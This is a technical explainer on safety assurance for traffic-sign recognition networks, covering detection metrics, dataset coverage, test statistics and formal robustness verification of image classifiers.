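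**Recall** is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and **precision** is the share of its detections that are real signs. Suppose the test images contain 200 stop signs and the detector makes 198 detections, of which 190 are correct. Its recall is 190/200, or 0.95, and its precision is 190/198, or 0.96.

Recall and precision both depend on the confidence threshold the tester sets. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more signs but also reports more false boxes. To calculate **average precision**, testers rank the boxes from most to least confident and recalculate recall and precision at each step down the list. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall, and a perfect score is 1. One common shortcut takes the best precision the detector reaches at or above each of eleven recall levels (0, 0.1 and so on up to 1) and averages the eleven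 values. **Mean average precision** (mAP) is the mean of the average precision over all classes.

MLR1 requires an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Because it covers only one class, good results on other signs cannot raise the score. If mAP were averaged over the 43 classes of GTSRB, a detector that was perfect on 42 of them but never found a stop sign would still score 0.98.

MLR2 requires the same score over a list of conditions:

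| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

These levels give 1,728 combinations, though some, such as strong glare in thick fog, will almost never occur. Hawkins also bases requirements for the training data on this list. The wording of MLR2 leaves open whether the network must reach 0.90 in every combination or only on average. If an average is enough, good results in clear daylight can make up for failure in fog at night.

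### One score for three requirements

Hawkins chose mAP because it combines recall, precision and bounding-box accuracy, and warns that developers must understand how these measures combine and must justify the threshold. The threshold is hard to justify for any of the three safety requirements.

A detector that finds 90% of the stop signs with no false boxes, but never finds the rest, passes MLR1 and falls short of the 95% in SR1. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and zero beyond, so the area under the curve is 0.90. In *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) describe a starker case, in which three detectors all have an average precision of 0.5. One finds half the objects and makes no false detections, another finds every object but adds a near-duplicate box to each, and the third falls in between. A car with the first detector would drive past half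 the stop signs, while a car with the second would stop at all of them. Average precision also depends only on the order of the confidence values, so developers cannot use it to choose the car's confidence threshold.

The precision measured for SR2 depends on how many of the test images contain a sign. A network might detect 95% of stop signs and report a false one in 1% of the images without any. If half of 10,000 test images contain a stop sign, it makes 4,750 correct detections and 50 false ones, a precision of 0.99. If only 100 contain one, which is closer to real driving, the same network makes 95 correct detections and 99 false ones, a precision of 0.49. A precision of 0.90 on a benchmark full of signs is therefore weak evidence about false detections on the road.

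SR3 is stated in metres, while overlap is measured in pixels. For a stop sign 75 cm wide at a distance of 80 metres, a box shifted sideways by a third of its width has an overlap of exactly 0.5, at the edge of failure, but misplaces the sign by only 25 cm. A box that is centred correctly but 10% too small in height and width has an overlap of 0.81 and passes easily. However, if the car judges distance from the sign's apparent size, it will place the sign nearly 9 metres too far away.

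Hawkins proposes calculating distances from the video and showing that any box that fails on overlap also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. A safety argument needs the converse, that any box that breaks the limit also fails on overlap. The undersized box is a counterexample, unless the car gets the distance from another source such as lidar.

Other work has found that mAP can overstate a detector's safety. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, reached an mAP of 0.64 on a public collection of road scenes but only 0.46 on a score designed to reflect safety. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), which concerns warnings for pedestrians with poor sight, uses per-class recall at a fixed confidence threshold as its main measure, because a loosely drawn box still triggers a warning but a missing one does not.

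The simplest alternative is to keep the requirements separate. Besides the limit on false detections, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* sets a maximum miss rate of 7% within 50 metres and a maximum position error of 50 cm. It also requires that, in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the system misses a pedestrian at most once. This is stricter than the 7% limit, so a developer cannot check it from the miss rate alone. If a detector missed 7% of images at random, about 4% of the runs would contain two or more misses, four times the permitted 1%.

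### From images to signs

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) supplies the step that Hawkins leaves out, using an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Pai starts from a safety analysis that permits the system to miss a sign in 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The system has twelve images in which to find the sign, a number that follows from the taxiing speed (30 knots), the pilot's reaction time, the braking, the distance at which detection must begin (85 metres) and the rate at which the network processes images. Software then confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of the twelve images, which need not be consecutive.

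Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If misses are independent of one another, the probability of exactly *m* misses in twelve images is

C(12, *m*) × *p*ᵐ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵐ

where C(12, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* images from twelve. Adding up the values for every *m* that is too large gives the probability of missing the sign altogether.

Pai requires six detections, so the system loses the sign after seven misses. The system then meets its target if *p* is at most about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, a recall of 90%. At that value the formula gives 5 missed signs in 100,000, a quarter of the limit from the safety analysis. Pai also calculates that estimating the network's error rate to within 0.012 with high confidence requires at least 26,393 independent test images.

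The same formula works for the stop sign. If recall is 95%, as in SR1, and the car needs nine detections in twelve images, it misses a sign when detection fails in four or more of them. The probability of that is 0.22%. With 500 signs per 1,000 miles, the car would miss about 1.1 of them, which is close to the one that the analysis permits, so the 95% now looks well chosen.

But a branch in front of the sign or a low sun behind it can spoil all twelve images. In the extreme case, the network detects the sign in every image or in none, and the car misses 5% of signs no matter how many detections it requires.

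| Detections needed | Signs missed if errors are independent | Signs missed if errors are fully dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 12 | 0.00005% | 5% |
| 9 of 12 | 0.22% | 5% |
| 11 of 12 | 12% | 5% |

Even slight dependence between misses of the same sign can make the car miss far more signs. Suppose the network never detects 1% of signs and misses the others at random in about 4% of images. Its recall is still 95%, but if the car needs nine detections to register a sign, it misses 1.1% of signs, five times as many as if misses were independent.

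Errors in real sequences are far from independent. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls assuming independence unrealistic because detections close together in time are highly correlated. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, measured the effect on traffic sign recognition. They took series of GTSRB images that show a sign growing larger as the car approaches, and added realistic rain, darkness, haze and dirt. Their network misread 7.89% of single images. A majority vote over ten images was still wrong for 3.69% of the signs, whereas with independent errors it would have been wrong for less than 0.06%. They attribute this to conditions such as weather, which change slowly or not at all during an approach, so the network repeats its mistake.

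Pai accepts that successive images are correlated, and treats the formula as a way to set requirements. Pai says testers must then check the system on realistic, correlated sequences. This is sound only if they measure the rate of missed signs directly, because a network with 90% recall on single images may meet the image requirement and still miss far more than 2 signs in 10,000. In the stop-sign example, a better main requirement would be that the car must confirm at least 99.8% of stop signs while it still has room to brake. The 95% figure for frames could remain as a target for training the network.

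### Why some confusions cost more

A detector either finds a stop sign or misses it, but a classifier with 43 classes can mistake one class for another in 1,806 ways. Plain accuracy weights all these mistakes equally, although some are more dangerous than others. If a driverless taxi reads 30 as 80, it may drive down a street where people are crossing with seven times the kinetic energy it should have. If it reads 80 as 30, the main risk is that another vehicle hits it from behind.

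Researchers have long proposed weighting errors by their consequences. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) gave the heaviest penalty to mistaking a pedestrian for background. In *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Liu, Kamale and colleagues priced the confusions among ten GTSRB signs in thousands of euros, based on fines and vehicle damage.

Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, graded every possible confusion in GTSRB as harmless, minor or severe, with weights of 0, 1 and 10. Their risk score multiplies the share of test images in each confusion by that confusion's weight and adds up the results. They tested several ways of combining three networks on about 6,300 images. One combination was 98.50% accurate, with 13 severe errors and 42 minor ones. Another was 98.40% accurate,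 with 11 severe errors and 24 minor ones, so it was safer by this score despite being less accurate. The difference of two severe errors could be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues assign the same severity to misreading a speed limit of 30 as 80 and misreading 80 as 30. An invented cost matrix for three signs shows how much that choice can matter.

| True sign | Read as 30 | Read as 80 | Read as stop |
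|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 80 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Stop | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose engineers test two classifiers on 1,000 images of each sign. Classifier A reads 30 as 80 eight times and 80 as 30 twice. Classifier B reads 30 as 80 twice and 80 as 30 fourteen times. Each also reads one 80 as a stop sign and one stop sign as 30. A is more accurate, with 12 errors to B's 18. But suppose the weights are 10 for reading 30 as 80, 2 for reading 80 as 30, 5 for reading 80 as a stop sign, and 10 for reading a stop sign as 30. The weighted total is then 80 + 4 + 5 + 10 = 99 for A and 20 + 28 + 5 + 10 = 63 for B, so B is the better choice. Gao and colleagues give each of these errors a weight of 10, which would favor A, with a total of 120 to B's 180.

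Such weights are a matter of judgement. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) uses weights of 1, 5 and 25 for a robot's detours, near misses and collisions, describes the ratio as an engineering judgement, and tests others. We can do the same here. If reading 80 as 30 has weight *w*, the total is 95 + 2*w* for A and 35 + 14*w* for B, so B has the lower total when *w* is below 5. Engineers who disagree about the exact weight can still agree on B if they all think that reading 80 as 30 is less than half as bad as reading 30 as 80.

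The loss assigned to each error also affects what the car should do when the classifier is unsure. If the classifier gives 80 a probability of 0.6 and 30 a probability of 0.4, the usual rule is to pick 80. But acting on 80 has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and acting on 30 has one of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the car should keep to 30. Liu and colleagues choose the sign type with the lowest risk in a similar way, but they average over only the worst few per cent of outcomes, so that many harmless readings don't outweigh a rare and very harmful error.

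No single matrix suits every car, because the same misreading does less harm on a dashboard display than in a driverless taxi. Engineers also have to account for how often the car meets each sign, because signs appear in different proportions on the road than in a benchmark. A sign without a number can deserve a high weight too. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) points out that a car that misclassifies a motorway or a built-up area will badly misjudge the permitted speed, so the sign at the start of a town matters as much as a 50 speed-limit sign.

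Once engineers have decided how harmful each confusion is, they can set a separate limit for each serious one, for example that the system may read 30 as 80 on no more than one sign in 10,000. These two signs differ only in their first digit, so in a classifier split into modules, the module that reads this digit would have to meet most of that requirement. In an undivided classifier, the requirement applies to the whole network.

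## Collecting data and testing the classifier

A network learns to recognise stop signs from labelled images, and testers use other labelled images to check how well it has learned. If neither collection contains a stop sign in heavy rain, the tests won't reveal whether the network can read one. Hawkins therefore follows the network requirements with five data requirements (DR), grouped under four criteria.

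| Criterion | Requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | DR1: images represent what the car's own camera will see | A different camera took them, with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| Relevance | DR2: all signs are ones found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so staff remove signs that do not apply in the UK |
| Accuracy | DR3: each box encloses the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Labellers receive training, and others check random samples |
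| Balance | DR4: equal numbers of images for every sign in the British regulations | Staff merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and leave out surplus speed-limit images |
| Completeness | DR5: images cover every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage | Synthetic images make up for a shortage of heavy rain |

Some of these measures fall short of the requirement. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) gives a collection of only German signs as its example of irrelevant data for a system on UK roads. Removing the signs that Britain doesn't use would still leave the collection without some British signs. The example has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, which matches GTSRB, a dataset with no sign for a speed limit of 40. DR4 is even harder to meet, because the British regulations define hundreds of signs.

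Merging the wildlife warnings into one class is harmless if the car should respond to all of them in the same way, but merging two speed limits would be dangerous.

Label accuracy matters more as the permitted error rate falls. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a test can't confirm an error rate of 1 in 10,000 unless someone examines every disagreement between the network and the labels. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) cites a network for grading eye scans that made 30% fewer errors when specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

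### What GTSRB contains

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012, *Man vs. Computer*) built GTSRB from about ten hours of video recorded on German roads in March, October and November 2010. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. Each time the car passed a sign, the camera took a series of pictures of it, which they call a track. A track had about 5 to 250 images, depending mainly on the car's speed.

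They discarded every track with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine tracks, then took 30 evenly spaced images from each remaining track. Otherwise, signs that cars pass slowly, such as stop signs, would have filled the collection with near-identical pictures. This left 51,840 images in 43 classes, with 30 images of each of 1,728 physical signs. The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which runs the benchmark, confirms that each physical sign appears in only one track.

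These rules also removed difficult material, including the 27 classes with the fewest signs. Signs that were in view only briefly are missing too, because recording 30 images at 25 frames a second takes 1.2 seconds. All the driving was in daytime, so the collection can't be used to test how a classifier performs at night.

GTSRB images are also close crops of single signs. They suit a classifier, but Hawkins trains a detector, which needs whole scenes. The Institut für Neuroinformatik's companion collection for detection, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, has only 900 images.

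GTSRB scores are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2011 final, a committee of convolutional networks classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, while human volunteers averaged 98.84%. The best score on the Institut für Neuroinformatik's leaderboard is 99.71%, and newer networks reach 99.9%. The pattern of mistakes is more useful. Most methods in the final confused speed limits mainly with other speed limits, and warning signs with other warning signs, because they recognised the shape but misread the number or symbol inside it.

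### How many combinations the data must cover

DR5 covers the same six factors as MLR2, which have 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3). It applies to each of the 43 classes, so the total is 74,304 combinations of class and factors. Even if each of the 52,000 images showed a different combination, more than 22,000 combinations would have no image.

Real coverage would be much lower, because the 30 images of a sign come from a single drive past it, usually in one kind of weather. If each physical sign in GTSRB covered one case, the collection would cover 1,728 of the 74,304 cases, or 2.3%. (The number of signs happens to equal the number of combinations.) DR5 requires only viable combinations, which raises coverage a little. If three quarters of the cases never occurred on the road, 18,576 would remain and GTSRB would cover 9% of them.

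The AMLAS guidance does a similar calculation for 43 road signs with only three factors: seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction. This gives 16,856 combinations, and the guidance accepts that most practical systems can't cover them all. Developers should instead identify the gaps and explain why each is acceptable.

A less demanding target is to cover every pair of levels, such as heavy rain with a damaged sign. The six factors have 183 such pairs, or 7,869 across 43 classes. But testing only pairs could miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. Splitting the classifier into modules would also shorten the list of combinations to cover. A module that only detects red borders needs its own dataset, but that dataset can pool all signs with red borders, so it has to cover two classes instead of 43.

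### What synthetic images can fill

Developers often fill gaps in their data with artificial images. Hawkins adds fog to existing pictures with simple mathematical models, and glare and rain with generative AI. People then check a random sample of these images. They can judge whether the rain looks realistic, but not whether it affects the network as real rain does.

Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025), in *Synset Signset Germany*, built a collection entirely from artificial images. They trained a network on photographs of more than 200 worn signs so that it could add dirt, scratches and faded colour to clean drawings. They then placed the signs in a simulated scene with varied lighting and added camera effects, including blur, noise and lens flare. The collection has 500 images in each of 211 classes, 105,500 in all, with a record of the settings used to generate each image. This solves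 the problem of class imbalance, because rare signs are as easy to generate as common ones.

They trained the same type of network, ConvNeXt-Small, on three collections and tested it on each. CATERED is an older synthetic collection from a driving simulator.

| Trained on | Tested on GTSRB (real) | Tested on Synset (synthetic) | Tested on CATERED (synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 99.9% | 89.4% | 77.1% |
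| Synset | 98.3% | 99.5% | 84.4% |
| CATERED | 76.4% | 50.0% | 86.1% |

Synset works well as training data. A network trained only on its synthetic images classified 98.3% of real signs correctly, although it made more than ten times as many errors as the network trained on GTSRB.

The synthetic collections are much less reliable as test data. The network trained on GTSRB misread about 0.1% of real signs, 10.6% of the signs in Synset and 22.9% in CATERED. A tester who had only Synset would overestimate this network's error rate on GTSRB about a hundredfold, and would choose the network trained on Synset even though it does worse on the real signs. Part of the gap may reflect a real weakness, since Synset includes night scenes and GTSRB does not, but measuring how much would require real night pictures. Sielemann and colleagues warn that test data must meet considerably higher demands than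 training data.

The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes the gap between performance on synthetic and real data to differences in the objects' appearance, the surroundings, the sensor, the background and the composition of the scene. Synset's known omissions include retroreflection, which makes a sign shine back at a car's headlights, and shadows from anything other than trees. A simulator contains only the effects that its developers built in, so it is poorly suited to finding the unknown triggering conditions that ISO 21448 covers.

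Synthetic images are most useful for comparisons that change only one thing. Sielemann and colleagues produced three sets of images, with no, medium and strong motion blur, and used them to test a network trained on GTSRB. Its robustness score, which is based on correct classifications, fell from 0.90 without blur to 0.88 with medium blur and 0.84 with strong blur. These results show roughly how quickly performance drops as blur increases, but not how often the car will misread a sign on the road.

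Developers should also avoid using the same tool to create both training and test images. A network trained on one program's artificial rain may pass a test that uses the same artificial rain and still fail in real rain.

### Why training and verification data differ

Hawkins divides the data into three sets. Developers train candidate networks on development data, compare them on internal test data, and use verification data for the final check of the one they choose.

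The equal numbers in DR4 help a network learn rare signs. Every training image shifts the weights a little, so a class with ten times as many images has roughly ten times the influence. In GTSRB, a third of the images show speed limits. Stallkamp and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier often mistook other round signs for speed limits, and they attribute these errors to the imbalance.

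A verification set with equal numbers of each type of sign would give the wrong error rate. Suppose speed limits make up 95% of the signs a car meets and warnings 5%, and the classifier misreads 0.1% of speed limits and 4% of warnings. On the road it misreads 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4%, or about 0.3% of signs. A test with equal numbers of each gives 2.05%, about seven times the rate on the road. If the two error rates were swapped, the test would still give 2.05%, but the rate on the road would be 3.8%.

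In Hawkins, the verification set has extra images at the extremes of each factor and of combinations that experts consider difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Hawkins says this set should not be balanced like the development data, and doesn't ask for it to match the conditions on the road. Adding difficult images is a good way to find failures, because a random sample of road images might contain no such cases. But the overall score then doesn't estimate how often the car will be wrong. To get that estimate, testers can use a second set that reflects what the car meets on the road, or measure the error rate in each condition and weight it by how often that condition occurs.

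The network's developers should not build the verification set. According to the AMLAS guidance, the verification team needs a different mindset from the developers, because its job is to find realistic ways to make the network fail. The guidance also says developers must not see the verification data. If they know the network fails on a certain picture of a snow-covered sign, they can train it until it gets that picture right, though it may still fail on other snowy signs. The separation should be greater for more critical networks, ranging from separate datasets to separate teams or organisations.

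The first round of the GTSRB competition shows what can happen without this separation. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) reports that teams could at first submit as many results as they liked and immediately see each score. A few filled the leaderboard with entries that probably differed only in minor settings. Choosing the best of many such entries favours settings that happen to suit the test images, so the best score overstates accuracy on new images. The top two first-round teams scored 98.98% and 98.97%, a difference of one or two images. The organisers introduced a limit of ten submissions and held the final on unpublished images.

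Testers must also keep all images of one physical sign in the same set. Stallkamp and colleagues did this in GTSRB. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing, but doesn't say whether images of the same sign stay together. If staff picked the images at random, nearly every sign in the test set would have about 24 of its 30 images in the training set. The network could then score well on the test by recognising signs it had already seen.

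### What an error-free test shows

Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* independent test images. Its true error rate, *p*, may still be above zero, because the test may have missed the images on which it fails. The probability of passing without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

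*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true error rate were any higher, the chance of an error-free test would have been less than 5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

| Error rate to rule out | Independent samples needed, with no errors |
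|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would then take 47,000 samples. Developers can't avoid this by correcting the error and retesting on the same images, because they have used those images to improve the network.

The GTSRB test set has 12,630 images, but they show only 421 physical signs, with 30 images of each. If the images were independent, a perfect score would put the error rate below 3/12,630, or 0.024%. If the classifier always got either all 30 images of a sign right or all 30 wrong, the test would amount to 421 samples, and the bound would be 3/421, or 0.7%.

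The truth lies between these extremes. Stallkamp and colleagues report that a single right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the winning entry's errors in 2011. About half of the images of that sign were so overexposed that the yellow centre had almost vanished, and the network misread those. Statisticians describe such clustering with a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. When there are 30 images in each group, they divide the total number of images by 1 + 29ρ to get the effective number of samples. This leaves about 3,200 effective samples and a bound of 0.09% if the correlation is 0.1, or about 815 and a bound of 0.37% if it is 0.5.

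For a requirement on whole signs, such as confirming 99.8% of stop signs, the sample size is the number of physical signs. The GTSRB test set has 421 signs in 43 classes, about ten per class. The approximation 3/*n* doesn't hold for so few samples. Under the exact formula, reading ten signs without an error rules out only error rates above 26%. The smallest classes have about two test signs, and reading both correctly rules out only rates above 78%.

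Showing that a classifier rarely makes one particular error takes just as much data. To show that it misreads no more than one "30" sign in 10,000 as "80", testers need to run it on 30,000 different "30" signs without seeing that error. A classifier made of several modules may need this much evidence for each module. Stallkamp and colleagues found about 240 signs per hour of driving. At that rate, recording the 3 million signs needed to show an error rate of 1 in a million would take more than 12,000 hours.

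### Unseen countries, rare signs and small images

These bounds apply only to signs and conditions like those in the test. TS-1M, a collection that Zhao and colleagues assembled in 2026, shows how much accuracy can fall for other signs and conditions. It combines published datasets from many countries, including GTSRB, with other images from the internet, and sorts them all into 454 classes. It has 1,267,558 images, about 975,000 of them originals and the rest altered copies. The test set has 233,611 images.

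Each original photograph stays in the same set as its altered copies, but Zhao and colleagues don't mention keeping different ones of the same physical sign together. Some signs may therefore appear in both training and test data, which would make the scores on the main test set too high.

The study compared 19 networks of three kinds. Supervised networks had first learned from labelled photographs of everyday objects, self-supervised networks from unlabelled photographs (for example, by filling in hidden patches), and vision-language models from pictures paired with text. All 19 were then trained further on TS-1M. The table shows the network of each kind that was most accurate on the main test set.

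| Test images | ConvNeXt (supervised) | SimMIM (self-supervised) | CLIP (vision-language) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 94.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Unseen datasets and regions | 91.4% | 90.8% | 93.5% |
| Rare classes | 87.8% | 87.1% | 92.9% |
| Small images | 90.9% | 90.0% | 93.1% |

For the second row, Zhao and colleagues chose ten datasets and trained the networks anew for each one, leaving out that dataset and, for nine of the ten, all other images from the same region. After this training without any German images, the 19 networks scored between 90% and 95% on GTSRB, with ConvNeXt-Small at 94.4%. The same type of network scored 99.9% when Sielemann and colleagues trained it on GTSRB, and 98.3% when they trained it on synthetic German signs. Synthetic pictures of the right country's signs apparently helped more than a large collection of real pictures from elsewhere. The comparison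 is rough, because the TS-1M network had 454 possible classes and the others had 43.

CLIP scored best on nine of the ten datasets, all but Germany's. It compares an image with a short text description of each class and chooses the closest match. The descriptions may help it with unfamiliar designs, but Zhao and colleagues caution that CLIP also differs from the other networks in its architecture and earlier training. Countries were excluded only from the training on TS-1M, so CLIP's earlier training data could have included photographs of their signs.

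The rare classes are those with fewer than 40 test images, and therefore fewer than about 180 training images. ConvNeXt misclassified 12.2% of the test images in these classes, twice its error rate on the main test set, while CLIP's error rate rose only from 4.7% to 7.1%. The last row covers images smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, which are typical of distant signs. Zhao and colleagues call them low-clarity images but selected them only by size, so the result is only weak evidence of how the models handle fog or glare.

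CLIP classified the rare signs more accurately than MobileNetV3, a small network designed for devices with limited power, which classified only 80.9% of them correctly. But CLIP needs more than 600 times as much computation per image. Two of the other vision-language models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, processed 4 and 8 images a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, too slow to read every frame from a camera that takes 30 a second.

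## Testing and proving robustness of an undivided classifier

A test checks one image at a time, and a photograph of a stop sign has far more near-identical variants than anyone could test. Suppose each of the 3,072 brightness values in a 32-by-32 colour picture can go up or down by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The picture then has about 10 to the power 1,466 variants that a person could not tell apart. A verifier is a program that tries to cover all these variants with one mathematical proof. Such a proof is stronger than any test, but it holds only for images close to one that someone has labelled.

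### What a verifier has to prove

The property in question is local robustness, which means that every input within a stated distance of a given image gets the same class. Let *x*₀ be the image, *c* its correct class and *s*(*x*, *j*) the score that the network gives to class *j* for an image *x*. The network is locally robust at *x*₀ up to a distance ε if

*s*(*x*, *c*) − *s*(*x*, *j*) > 0

for every other class *j* and every image *x* in which no brightness value differs from *x*₀ by more than ε. The softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the verifier can ignore it. With the 43 classes of GTSRB, it has 42 of these gaps to check around each image.

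Testers usually start with an attack, because a single counterexample is enough to disprove robustness. A common method calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the gap, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that narrows it, and pulls back any pixel that has changed by more than ε. It repeats this many times from different starting points. If the gap closes, anyone can check the result by running the network on the altered image. If it doesn't, the attack may have missed a counterexample, and only a proof can rule that out.

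### A proof with two neurons

Take an image of only two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both with brightness 6, and let each change by up to 1. The network has two hidden neurons,

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁),

and two scores,

*s*₃₀ = 5 − *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *s*₈₀ = 2 + 2*h*₂.

For the original image, both neurons are 0, the scores are 5 and 2, and the network reads "30". The verifier has to show that the network still reads "30" under every permitted change.

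The verifier first passes **intervals** through the layers. Both pixels lie between 5 and 7, so their difference lies between −2 and 2, and each neuron lies between 0 and 2. That puts *s*₃₀ between 3 and 7 and *s*₈₀ between 2 and 6. These ranges overlap, so the verifier can't yet exclude "80".

These ranges are too pessimistic. The score for 30 reaches its minimum when *h*₂ is 0, and the score for 80 reaches its maximum when *h*₂ is 2, which can't both happen in the same image. The verifier therefore bounds the **gap** directly:

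*s*₃₀ − *s*₈₀ = 3 − *h*₁ − *h*₂.

With both neurons at 2, the gap is −1. This is better than the −3 from the separate ranges, but still not positive.

The verifier now **splits** the problem into two cases. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, then *h*₂ is 0, *h*₁ is at most 2, and the gap is at least 1. If *x*₂ is larger, the two neurons swap roles and the gap is again at least 1. These two cases cover every possibility, so the network is robust at this image for ε = 1.

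Bounding each neuron's output with a straight line can often make splitting unnecessary. If *z* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, the two neurons' inputs are *z* and −*z*. When *z* is between −2 and 2, max(0, *z*) never exceeds *z*/2 + 1, so *h*₁ ≤ *z*/2 + 1 and *h*₂ ≤ −*z*/2 + 1. The *z* terms cancel when these bounds are added, so *h*₁ + *h*₂ is at most 2 and the gap is at least 1. The lines preserve the information that both neurons depend on the same pixels, which intervals lose.

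If each pixel may change by 2, the network is no longer robust. For *x*₁ = 8 and *x*₂ = 4, the scores are 1 for "30" and 2 for "80". The threshold is ε = 1.5, where the gap between the scores can shrink to zero.

### Why a proof can take too long

A real network has thousands of neurons. The verifier needs no split for a neuron that stays above zero, or stays below it, for all permitted images. Every other neuron may need a split, and *k* splits can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, so fifty splits can produce up to about 10¹⁵.

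This is probably unavoidable in general. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for networks of these max(0, *z*) neurons, called ReLUs. This means a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The usual demonstration turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to find out whether any choice of true-or-false values meets every condition in a list. Each condition links three values, for example "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron max(0, *b* − *a* − *c*) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 otherwise. The network has one such neuron per condition, and their sum is zero only for a solution. Further neurons exclude in-between values such as 0.5. A verifier that could always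 quickly determine whether the sum can be zero would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many cases are much easier. The annual verification contest VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all 100 this year. Still, nobody can tell a car maker in advance how long it will take to verify a particular network on a particular image.

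### What "unknown" and "timeout" mean to an assessor

A verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample, stops without an answer ("unknown") or runs out of time ("timeout"). An unknown usually means that the bounds were too loose and the attack found nothing. More time may resolve a timeout, but a tool that never splits cases will return the same unknown however long it runs. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gives none for an unknown or a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

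An assessor should treat both inconclusive results as missing evidence. A safety case can't count them as proofs, though they don't show that the network is unsafe. Figures from Ladner and colleagues show how much this can matter. The two networks below classify small photographs of ten kinds of object, and the verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. The permitted change was 2 brightness levels out of 255.

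| Network | Read correctly | Proved robust | Timeout | Actual robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| Wider version | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |

The last column adds the timeouts to the proofs to get an upper limit on robustness. The verifier proved clearly more images robust for the standard network, but the wider network might be more robust because its upper limit is higher. The verifier timed out on more than twice as many of the wider network's images. Both networks were trained with a method meant to make proofs easier.

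An assessor also needs a reason to trust a tool when it reports a property as proved. One benchmark in the 2025 contest consisted of 50 problems in which the designers had hidden a counterexample. The tables in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) show that two established university tools wrongly reported some of these as proved: NeuralSAT 12 and CORA 18. A wrong proof is worse than a timeout because it can be mistaken for evidence. The organisers' long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

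Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that changed the network's answer on one machine but not on another, because the two rounded numbers differently. Such cases lie very close to the boundary between classes, but they matter for a car because its chip often stores the weights with fewer digits than the computer that ran the verifier. The proof should therefore apply to the version of the network that the car will run.

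### The traffic-sign benchmark

VNN-COMP has had a traffic-sign benchmark since 2023. Mădălina Erașcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara proposed it. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes the benchmark's three networks. All three are binarized, meaning that their weights, neuron outputs or both can only be −1 or +1. This makes them small and fast enough for cheap hardware.

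| Image size | Parameters | Accuracy on German signs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1.78 million | 96.5% |
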